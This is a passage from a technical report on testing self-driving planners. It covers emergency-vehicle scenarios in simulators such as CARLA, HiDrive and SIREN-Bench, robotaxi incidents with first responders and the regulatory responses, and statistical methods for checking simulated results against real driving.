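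*SteerVLA* (2026) reports average Driving Scores of 70.00 for SimLingo and 76.00 for its own planner, also called SteerVLA, on Bench2Drive's five routes with this event. With the 0.7 penalty for failing to yield, a planner that otherwise drives all five routes perfectly but never yields scores exactly 70, and one that yields on a single route scores (100 + 4 × 70) / 5 = 76. The matching scores suggest that SimLingo never yielded and SteerVLA yielded once.

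*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) introduces BevAD, a planner whose larger version learned to merge into slower traffic and let an emergency vehicle through after its developers gave it more training data. The smaller version did not learn this. Earlier planners failed because they lacked cameras covering the area behind the car or had too little training data. However, the emergency vehicle in the scripted scenario always approaches quickly from behind, so a planner could pass the test by moving over for any fast vehicle, without recognising an ambulance.

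CARLA also has two events in which an emergency vehicle crosses a junction without the right of way. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a flaw in the rule-based expert that supplies training examples for these events. The expert sometimes went first when it calculated that it could get across before the emergency vehicle arrived. *PlanT 2.0* adds rules to prevent this, because a planner trained on those examples could learn to do the same.

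CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives failing to yield and running a red light the same coefficient, 0.40. Either one alone reduces the score for a completed route to 100 / (1 + 0.40) = 71 points. If an ambulance came up behind a car waiting at a red light, the car would lose 29 points whether it crossed the line to clear the way or stayed put. CARLA's yielding event avoids this conflict by taking place on a motorway.

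### HiDrive: when breaking a rule is the right answer

*HiDrive* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on a newer version of CARLA. Its 330 routes, each about 150 m long, test 30 abilities. In one, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind at a red light, and the planner has to decide whether it can safely cross to make room. Another covers more ordinary yielding to emergency vehicles, and a third tests whether the car pulls over when police order it to.

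Each route's score is the share completed, multiplied by a legal score and an ethics score. Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle halves the ethics score. Running a red light normally multiplies the legal score by 0.7, but carries no penalty in the emergency scenario. A car that completes the route scores 100 if it safely crosses the red light to make way, and 50 if it does not make way. A car that fails to obey a police stop scores zero.

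Xia and colleagues ran ten end-to-end planners, all trained on Bench2Drive's data. The best, KnowVal, averaged 46.6 overall, and SimLingo averaged 42.3. On the group of routes with the hardest dilemmas, which includes the red-light scenario, KnowVal scored 47.9. All ten did better on these dilemmas than on the basic driving tasks. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the basic tasks offering more chances to crash or get stuck. A car can also often finish its route after making the wrong ethical choice.

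Xia and colleagues report no results for individual scenarios, so it is unclear how often any planner gave way. The ethics score is a poor substitute because every route starts with a full score and only an offence lowers it, so a car that gets stuck before the ambulance arrives may lose no points. UniAD completed only 28% of the dilemma routes on average but had an ethics score of 85.2 on them.

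### SIREN-Bench: traffic that rearranges itself

In CARLA and HiDrive, developers write each emergency event in advance. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) instead gives rules to the emergency vehicle and the drivers around it and lets the encounter develop. It runs SUMO and CARLA together at 20 steps a second. SUMO moves the traffic across the whole road network. When a car comes within 40 m of the emergency vehicle, CARLA takes over its detailed motion, then hands it back to SUMO at 50 m. The 10 m difference stops cars near the boundary from switching back and forth between the two simulators.

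Four levels set how the other drivers behave, and seven templates set the situation:

| Level | Siren | Other drivers | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Off | Drive normally; the emergency vehicle has no privileges | None released |
| L1 | Off | Drive normally | S3 and S4: red light; S5 and S6: stop sign |
| L2 | On | Change lane to clear the path | S2: cars merge out of the emergency vehicle's lane |
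| L3 | On | Pull to the edge of the lane and stop | S1: drives between two queues; S7: turns right on the shoulder |

S3 and S5 have traffic going the same way through the junction, and S4 and S6 have crossing traffic. At L3, SUMO marks the cars that should make way. CARLA steers each one to the edge of its lane at about 15 km/h and holds it there until the emergency vehicle has passed. A car with no room to move tries again at the next step, so corridors can form late or incompletely without being scripted to do so. If the emergency vehicle has been almost stationary behind a blocker for 3 s, it looks for a gap and pushes through at 20 km/h with its normal collision avoidance switched off.

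### How models did on SIREN-Bench

Zhu and colleagues first tested how well models predict where vehicles will be over the next five seconds. They compared the models with two simple baselines, IDM and the assumption that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. The table shows the average displacement error in metres.

| Predictor | S1, queues | S6, stop sign | S7, shoulder | Mean of all seven |
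|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.63 | 2.86 | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| IDM | 2.23 | 3.29 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| DeMo with RealMotion | 1.62 | 2.50 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| EMP-D | 1.67 | 3.50 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| BAT | 9.14 | 8.40 | 3.42 | 7.08 |

None of the seven learned predictors beat the constant-velocity guess on average. Constant velocity is probably a strong guess here because cars that have pulled over or are queuing stay where they are. The learned models had also trained on other data, some of it only from motorways, and none on SIREN-Bench. When Zhu and colleagues took six predictions from each of four models and counted only the closest, the average errors fell to between 0.61 and 0.74 m. These models could often produce a good path but did not select it as their main prediction.

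Zhu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from how other drivers respond to the emergency vehicle. The evidence for this is weak, because S6, the hardest template for seven of the nine methods, is an L1 template with the siren off, in which no driver has been told to yield. The other cars only avoid the emergency vehicle as they would any car that runs a stop sign. Running the same scenes at L0 would show how much of the error the emergency vehicle adds. Zhu and colleagues designed L0 for such comparisons but did not include it in the first release.

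Detection showed a different pattern, with four lidar-based detectors finding vehicles least reliably when traffic was clearing a path. Their mean average precision (a 0 to 1 score for finding objects without false detections) was about 0.42 in S1 and 0.41 in S2, compared with 0.63 and 0.61 in the red-light templates. Cars that have moved to the side of their lanes stand close together and partly hide one another. The benchmark labels every vehicle as a car, so the detectors did not have to tell a fire engine from a van.

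In the last test, five vision-language models, which take in video and text, sorted 105 clips into normal driving, near misses and collisions. The published percentages work out to these counts for four of them:

| | Normal | Near miss | Collision | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clips | 74 | 25 | 6 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 105 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B | 57 | 0 | 48 | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38 | 64 | 3 | 50 |
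| Gemma3-12B | 10 | 80 | 15 | 28 |

Qwen had the highest accuracy, 70%, because it called every clip normal. MiniCPM was the only model to identify any collisions. It found three of the six but also raised 45 false alarms. The fifth model, LLaVA-Llama3-8B, called 104 clips near misses. No model correctly identified clips of all three kinds. All five are small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and had no training on these clips, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

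SIREN-Bench's prediction and detection results rest on one recorded episode per template, all on the same map. A difference between two templates could therefore come from the number of cars or the layout of one junction. The cameras and lidar are on the emergency vehicle, but a self-driving car would have to detect that vehicle from in front or from the side, often with other traffic in the way. SIREN-Bench contains no such view. It also has no test in which a planner drives one of the cars that must yield, although the platform could support one.

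### Fire engines and robotaxis in San Francisco

Shortly after 10 p.m. on 17 August 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, entered a junction in San Francisco on a green light, and a fire engine hit it. Police said that the fire engine had its siren and lights on, and the taxi's passenger went to hospital (Fortune, *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half*, 2023). According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), buildings hid the fire engine until it was very close to the junction, and it was in the oncoming lane to get past the red light, which made its path harder to predict. Cruise said the taxi detected the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise and started to brake, but too late.

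California's Department of Motor Vehicles opened an investigation and had Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. That October, Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (2023) announced that the company's cars would slow to 70% of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren, before the emergency vehicle came into view, and would better predict whether a fire engine was about to run a red light. The company also arranged email alerts from the city's emergency services and let first responders move its cars by hand.

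Slowing early shortens stopping distance more than proportionally, because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. Suppose a fire engine comes out from behind a building 1.2 s before it and the car would collide. At 10 m/s, the car is 12 m from the collision point but needs 13.3 m to stop if it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². At 7 m/s, it is 8.4 m away and needs 7.6 m, so it can stop in time.

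Many of the complaints about self-driving cars in 2023 were that they stopped in the wrong place. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, described them blocking roads and firehouse doors and driving through emergency tape, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured*. She said it was not her firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles" (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off*).

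In one case, two Cruise cars stalled where an ambulance crew was treating a patient. The fire department wrote that they had blocked two lanes, but video that Cruise shared with Understanding AI for *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* shows both cars in the same lane, with other traffic squeezing past. One car stood there for more than six minutes. Whether the stalled cars delayed the ambulance is still in dispute. The article also mentions fire department reports on more than 60 incidents.

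### Regulators in 2026

Such incidents were still occurring three years later. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's cars may avoid many of the risks of human drivers but also disrupt emergency responses. New rules in Texas require robotaxi companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan, after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

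In July, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that their makers fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). The agency wanted changes by the end of the month (KFBK News Radio, 2026, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*). First responders in San Francisco were still complaining of blocked routes and delays, and a city supervisor called for fines (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*).

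California then introduced penalties for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The six-minute stall at the ambulance scene in 2023 would fall far below that threshold. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video of a Waymo car in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were holding up traffic.

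### Which encounters the simulators include

The next table matches these encounters with the closest scenarios that public benchmark developers list. Companies also run private tests, which outsiders cannot check.

| Encounter | Closest public test |
|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle comes up from behind | CARLA, Bench2Drive and HiDrive |
| Fire engine runs a red light at a junction | CARLA's crossing events; SIREN-Bench, but without a planner |
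| Fire engine uses the oncoming lane | HiDrive's wrong-way drivers, who are not emergency vehicles |
| Car stalls at an emergency scene | HiDrive's accident scenes, in part |
| Police hold up traffic | HiDrive, but only when police stop the ego vehicle |
| Fire hoses, emergency tape, firehouse doors | None |

The best-covered encounter, an ambulance approaching from behind, is the one these news reports mention least. The 2023 collision combined a blind corner, a siren, a red light and a vehicle in the oncoming lane. SUMO's emergency vehicles can already overtake in the oncoming lane, so a developer could build a similar junction in a simulator like SIREN and have a planner drive the taxi. Adding the siren would take extra work, because CARLA's leaderboard gives planners no microphone.

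Training on CARLA's accident events may also lead a planner to respond wrongly to a police blockade. In scenario 12, an accident, a construction site or a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the planner has to change lane and drive past. None of the listed events rewards a planner for waiting behind stationary police cars when there is room to pass.

With so few tests, the rate of rare failures is also uncertain. Cruise counted more than 168,000 encounters with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. A planner that failed once in 10,000 encounters would have failed about 17 times over that period. Showing a failure rate that low at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. At the same confidence, passing all five of Bench2Drive's emergency routes shows only that a planner fails less than 45% of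 the time.

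## Comparing simulated results with real driving

A developer who picks the planner with the best simulated score wants it to be the best on the road too. The direct way to check is to test several planners in both the simulator and real traffic, then compare the rankings. Many published studies compare some part of a simulator with reality, but far fewer compare planner rankings.

### What researchers have measured

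In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a scientific literature database for work on the reality gap published since 2018. They found 4,195 publications and kept 235 peer-reviewed studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) tried to reduce it and 56 only measured it. Nearly all the studies reported some kind of evaluation, and 132 compared simulated results with real ones.

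The studies usually compared parts of the test, such as sensor data or the car's path, rather than its outcome. Sensor data or object detection was compared in 107 studies, the speed or path of the driving system in 96, the physical response of the car in 37, and safety outcomes such as collisions in 34. Only 61 studies reported measures from more than one of these four groups, and three reported all four. Eight gave a pass rate or the rate at which a person had to take over.

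The search excluded industry reports, so companies may have made more comparisons between simulated and real driving than were counted. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished ones, and 80% of the published studies released no code or data either.

### Why resemblance does not settle the verdict

A simulator flaw affects a test result only if it changes the car's driving enough to turn a pass into a fail, or a fail into a pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the effect on driving and the effect on the result each need their own evidence. Better images may not change the driving, for example, and a tiny timing error can change the result of a test that was already close.

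Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle 11 m away. Braking takes 8.3 m. If the simulated brakes respond after 0.2 s, the car stops after 10.3 m and avoids the obstacle. If the real brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the car needs 11.3 m and hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. With the obstacle 20 m away, the car would stop in time with either delay. A simulator can therefore match real outcomes in thousands of easy tests and still be wrong in the few that matter, where the car has little room to stop.

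The overall agreement rate can hide this. Suppose a car drives the same 100 tests in simulation and on a track, and fails five on the track.

| Simulator | Real failures found | False alarms | Verdicts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Stricter | 4 of 5 | 6 | 93% |

The simulator that passes every test agrees with real driving more often, but it cannot find faults. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for public sets of paired simulated and real runs, with missed failures reported separately from false alarms and routine tests separately from borderline ones.

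Agreement between two simulators cannot replace a comparison with real driving, because both may contain the same error. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, but this does not show whether either benchmark predicts driving on real roads.

### Four versions of the same test on a small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made the comparison with a small model car on indoor tracks a few metres across. They rebuilt the car and tracks in a simulator and ran hundreds of matched tests in four ways:

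- Everything was simulated.
- The real car moved on the real floor, but its software received simulated images.
- The real car used its own camera and depth sensor, with virtual obstacles drawn into the data.
- Everything was real.

One of the driving systems tested had separate perception and planning stages, and another turned camera images directly into driving commands. The car had to keep to its lane and avoid two obstacles. In the harder layout, one obstacle stood on a bend and the other just after the bend, which left the car little time to detect them.

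The fully simulated tests understated how much real runs vary, because the simulated car moved too perfectly. Putting the real car on the floor made its movements more realistic, but the images were still simulated. Only the tests that added virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the failures seen in the real runs. Differences in what the car sensed changed its behaviour more than differences in how it steered and braked.

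This supports testing with real sensor data where possible, at least for finding obstacles. But the obstacles stood still, so the experiment provides no evidence about simulated drivers, and a model car at walking pace has very different braking distances from a real one. Aich and colleagues also repeated their comparison of test measures with a small-scale car, and report that the measure they had developed in CARLA still worked.

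### Full-size cars

Companies supply much of the evidence from full-size cars. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets from large numbers of small coloured blobs and renders new camera views from them. Its developers ran the same onboard software on real roads and in the rebuilt scenes, then measured how far the simulated path drifted from the real one. They used 50 clips in which the car either followed another vehicle, over an average of 110 m, or responded to one cutting in, over an average of 180 m.

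Errors in the images, the traffic and the simulated car's motion could all add to the drift. To isolate the effect of the images, the developers repeated the test, giving the planner the perception results from the real drive instead of the simulated car's own. After comparing the drift in the two versions, they concluded that their rendered images were good enough to use in place of the real drive's perception results.

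The test shows whether a simulator can reproduce a past drive, but not whether the simulator would correctly rank two versions of the software.

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Motional, the company behind nuPlan, compared their planner with others in simulation and on real roads. Their planner searches through possible sequences of acceleration and braking, keeps up to 100 promising ones, and uses a model trained on 1,360 hours of human driving to choose the most human-like. The tests covered more than 7,000 nuPlan scenarios from Las Vegas and then over 500 miles of roads in the same area. They report that their planner gave the best overall balance of safety, progress and comfort.

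The simulated cars replayed their recordings, so Tomov and colleagues limited each simulation to 20 s and treated collisions from behind as a sign that the planner was slower than the human, not as a safety result. The comparison covers only lane following and keeping a distance from the car ahead. A driver cutting in can affect the results, but the planner never has to negotiate a lane change itself.

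Five hundred miles is enough to reveal jerky braking or frequent takeovers. It is far too short to compare crash rates.

Preparing for the road tests also exposed slow planning, a fault that a simulator can miss. One version of the planner used a neural network at every stage of its search and took about 0.91 s per decision on a single processor thread, the same limit as on the car. The version chosen for the later experiments used the car-following formula IDM instead and took 0.01 s. At 10 m/s, a car travels 9 m during the slower calculation. A simulator that pauses while the planner computes gives both versions the same time to react.

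### Xiaomi's six versions

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes the most direct test of whether a simulator ranks driving policies in the same order as real driving. Xiaomi's simulator generates video for up to seven cameras as the car drives, and the company's driving software receives the video as if it came from real cameras. Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving policy in the simulator and in real vehicles. The paper reports that the versions ranked in the same order in both, with a correlation of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking.

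Xiaomi does not explain the minus sign. The more likely explanation is that one figure rises as driving improves and the other falls. For instance, a higher simulated score might go with fewer hazardous lane changes per kilometre on the road. In that case, −0.88 would show agreement as strong as +0.88 would if both figures rose with better driving. If both figures instead counted bad events, a negative correlation would mean that versions with more trouble in simulation tended to have less on the road, which contradicts the claim that the rankings match.

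With only six versions, both correlations are very uncertain. By Fisher's approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.99 for the first and from 0.09 to 0.98 for the second, ignoring the sign. If the first correlation stayed at 0.88, Xiaomi would need about 18 versions to raise the lower end of its interval to 0.7.

A high correlation can also come from one very bad version. Suppose six versions make 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 dangerous lane changes per 1,000 km on the road, and the simulator predicts 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 20. The correlation is 0.92, higher than either of Xiaomi's, but the simulator ranks the other five versions in reverse order.

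*SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on testing robots in simulation, therefore adds a measure of ranking errors. For each version, it finds the largest difference in real results between that version and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all versions, which gives 2.7 dangerous lane changes per 1,000 km in the example. The penalty is small when the simulator swaps two nearly equal versions and large when it ranks a much worse version above a better one.

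Xiaomi says its simulated and real rankings matched, which is stronger evidence than the correlations. Six versions can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match on one measure would rarely happen by luck. But successive versions of one company's software usually improve, and a fairly crude simulator might detect that trend. Predicting which of two similar versions is better, or spotting an update that made the car worse, would be a harder test. Xiaomi also presents the two measures as examples and doesn't say what distance the real tests covered.

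Xiaomi's engineers also trained a planner in the simulator and tested it there on 1,000 scenes. It crashed in 0.4% of them, against 1.2% for the better of two other planners. That is eight fewer crashes, but the planner had the advantage of training in the same simulator, and the comparison included no road test.

### Simulators with replaceable parts

NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim could help separate the causes of a wrong verdict. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), AlpaSim runs the image renderer, the driving policy and the physics as separate services. NVIDIA's developers replaced the usual renderer with a video-generating model and kept the rest of the system, with some changes to its interfaces. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using such simulators to change one component at a time and see which changes alter a verdict. A tester could do the same with traffic by running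 a planner among replayed, rule-based and learned cars, then checking which kind best predicts the planner's results on the road.

AlpaSim's 2026 public challenge does not compare simulated results with real driving. *Argus* (2026) reports that the challenge's road users replay the recording, in scenes of about 20 s on one track and 5.5 s on the other. A planner's rank in the challenge depends on how it handles realistic images, but not on how it handles drivers who respond to it.

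Waymo has announced a model that generates data for several sensors. A model like this may match recordings closely and still fail when the car leaves the recorded path. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose testing such models from new viewpoints, and checking how other road users react and whether the scene stays consistent over time and across sensors.

### Using a few road tests to correct many simulated ones

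A simulator need not be exact to be useful. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, most of them at NVIDIA, use a set of drives that exist in both forms to correct a larger set that exists only in simulation. Their estimate of the average road result is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ (F_i − β × G_i) + (1/k) × Σ (β × G'_j)

Here F_i is the result of road drive i, and G_i is the result of simulating the same drive, for each of n drives. The k values G'_j come from other drives that were only simulated, and β is a weight that depends on how closely the road and simulated results are correlated.

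Suppose a car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 m over 100 road drives. Simulating those drives gives an average of 9 m, and simulating 10,000 others gives 9.5 m. With a weight of 1 on the difference between the simulated averages, the estimate is 10 + (9.5 − 9) = 10.5 m. Both simulated averages are a metre too low, so the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The larger set shows that the car happened to come slightly closer to other vehicles than usual in the 100 road drives.

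The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the simulated and real results:

variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

Var(F) is the variance of the road results. As the number of simulated drives grows without limit, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the variance of the estimate approaches 1 − ρ² times its value from road tests alone. If ρ² is 0.5, simulation can at best halve the variance, which doubling the number of road tests would also do.

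| Correlation ρ | ρ² | Variance left, at best | Equivalent to multiplying road tests by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.18 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 19% | 5 |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 1% | 100 |

Luo and colleagues applied the method to an internal NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. They had 138 paired drives through junctions and 781 that were only simulated. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimated average fell by 82.9%. This reduced the uncertainty in the average from about ±2.0 m to ±0.8 m. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 road drives to match this precision. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance for the same measure fell by 69.5%.

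The test conditions made a high correlation, here 0.995, easier to achieve. The same policy drove in both the real and simulated runs, and the simulator started from a reconstruction of the real scene, so a tight junction would bring cars close together in both. This correlation compares different drives by one policy, whereas Xiaomi's compares different policies. A simulator could do very well on the first comparison, and its results could still fail to distinguish between two planners.

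The method helps little when the simulator is poor. Luo and colleagues also tried it on a four-legged robot, but the simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and they still needed all 200 real tests. A learned correction that accounted for the robot's commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62 and reduced the number of real tests needed to 145.

The correction assumes that the road drives and the simulated drives have the same mix of conditions. If the simulator's values are a metre too low in sunshine and three metres too low in rain, and sunshine is more common in the road drives than in the simulated ones, the correction does not fully remove the error. Luo and colleagues note that developers often break this assumption by collecting interesting or dangerous drives.

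The method is also of little use for rare crashes because it estimates averages. If none of the 138 road drives or 781 simulated drives includes a crash, the formula gives a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty. Estimating a crash rate requires the other methods described earlier, with realistic rates of human error.

### How authorities treat simulated evidence

Regulators accept simulated tests, but they ask for evidence that the simulator is suitable for the claim being tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that the United Nations guidelines on assessing automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. Developers should justify relying on simulation in conditions that those comparisons did not cover.

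The European Union set similar conditions in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurate and correct they are, whether the people using them are qualified, and whether the tools fit the purpose.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also checks simulation models against physical tests. Its procedure allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly. A simulation that does this can show that a car brakes properly for a pedestrian it has detected, but not that it would detect the pedestrian.

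These rules leave open how large a difference between simulated and real driving is acceptable, which depends on the test. A simulated car that stops within half a metre of where the real one does may be accurate enough for one test but not for another. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for limits tied to particular claims, and for a verdict to remain unresolved when a plausible simulator error could reverse it. In the braking example, the result would be unresolved for the obstacle at 11 m and a pass for the one at 20 m.

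Evidence can also go out of date. Retraining the driving software or replacing a sensor model may invalidate some earlier comparisons but not others. Repeating every physical test after each update would lose much of the saving that simulation offers. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose identifying which claims an update affects and running new paired tests for those.

China's mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. A draft revision of the road traffic law would also hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while the automated system is active, according to Xiao (2026) in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with the Turing Award winner Sifakis"), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That would give companies a direct reason to worry about a simulator that misses failures.

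### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, told Xiao that the industry still has no scientific method for proving a robotaxi safe. Some companies offer their simulated mileage as evidence of safety. One American company claims 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which Sifakis calls technically meaningless.

Ten billion simulated miles is about 36 times Kalra and Paddock's minimum distance, and would be very strong evidence if the miles were real. But a simulation may be free of crashes only because its drivers never make mistakes, as in the Michigan researchers' test with SUMO.

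Sifakis wants companies to show how simulated miles relate to real ones and to state the weather, roads and vehicle settings behind them. Paired tests like those Luo and colleagues use could partly establish that relationship for average performance.

His other demand is harder to meet because engineers have no complete list of dangerous traffic situations, so they cannot say what share of them a set of simulated miles contains. With ordinary software, they can measure coverage, for example by checking that their tests have run every line of a program. A billion simulated miles on quiet suburban roads might include very few dangerous situations that the first million did not.

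The Chinese ride-hailing company Cao Cao plans to check simulated tests against tests with real vehicles, beginning with one frequent task, picking up and dropping off passengers. Using data from 11 years of operation, it will examine where the car may stop, how it behaves while stopping, and how passengers reach it. Sifakis supports this approach, but he has advised the company since June 2026, so his support is not independent.

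Breaking driving into parts makes coverage easier to define. Sifakis estimates that a self-driving car performs about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, which engineers can verify one by one. They must also verify combinations of manoeuvres, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 3,375 possible sequences of three, even without varying the weather, the road or the behaviour of other drivers.
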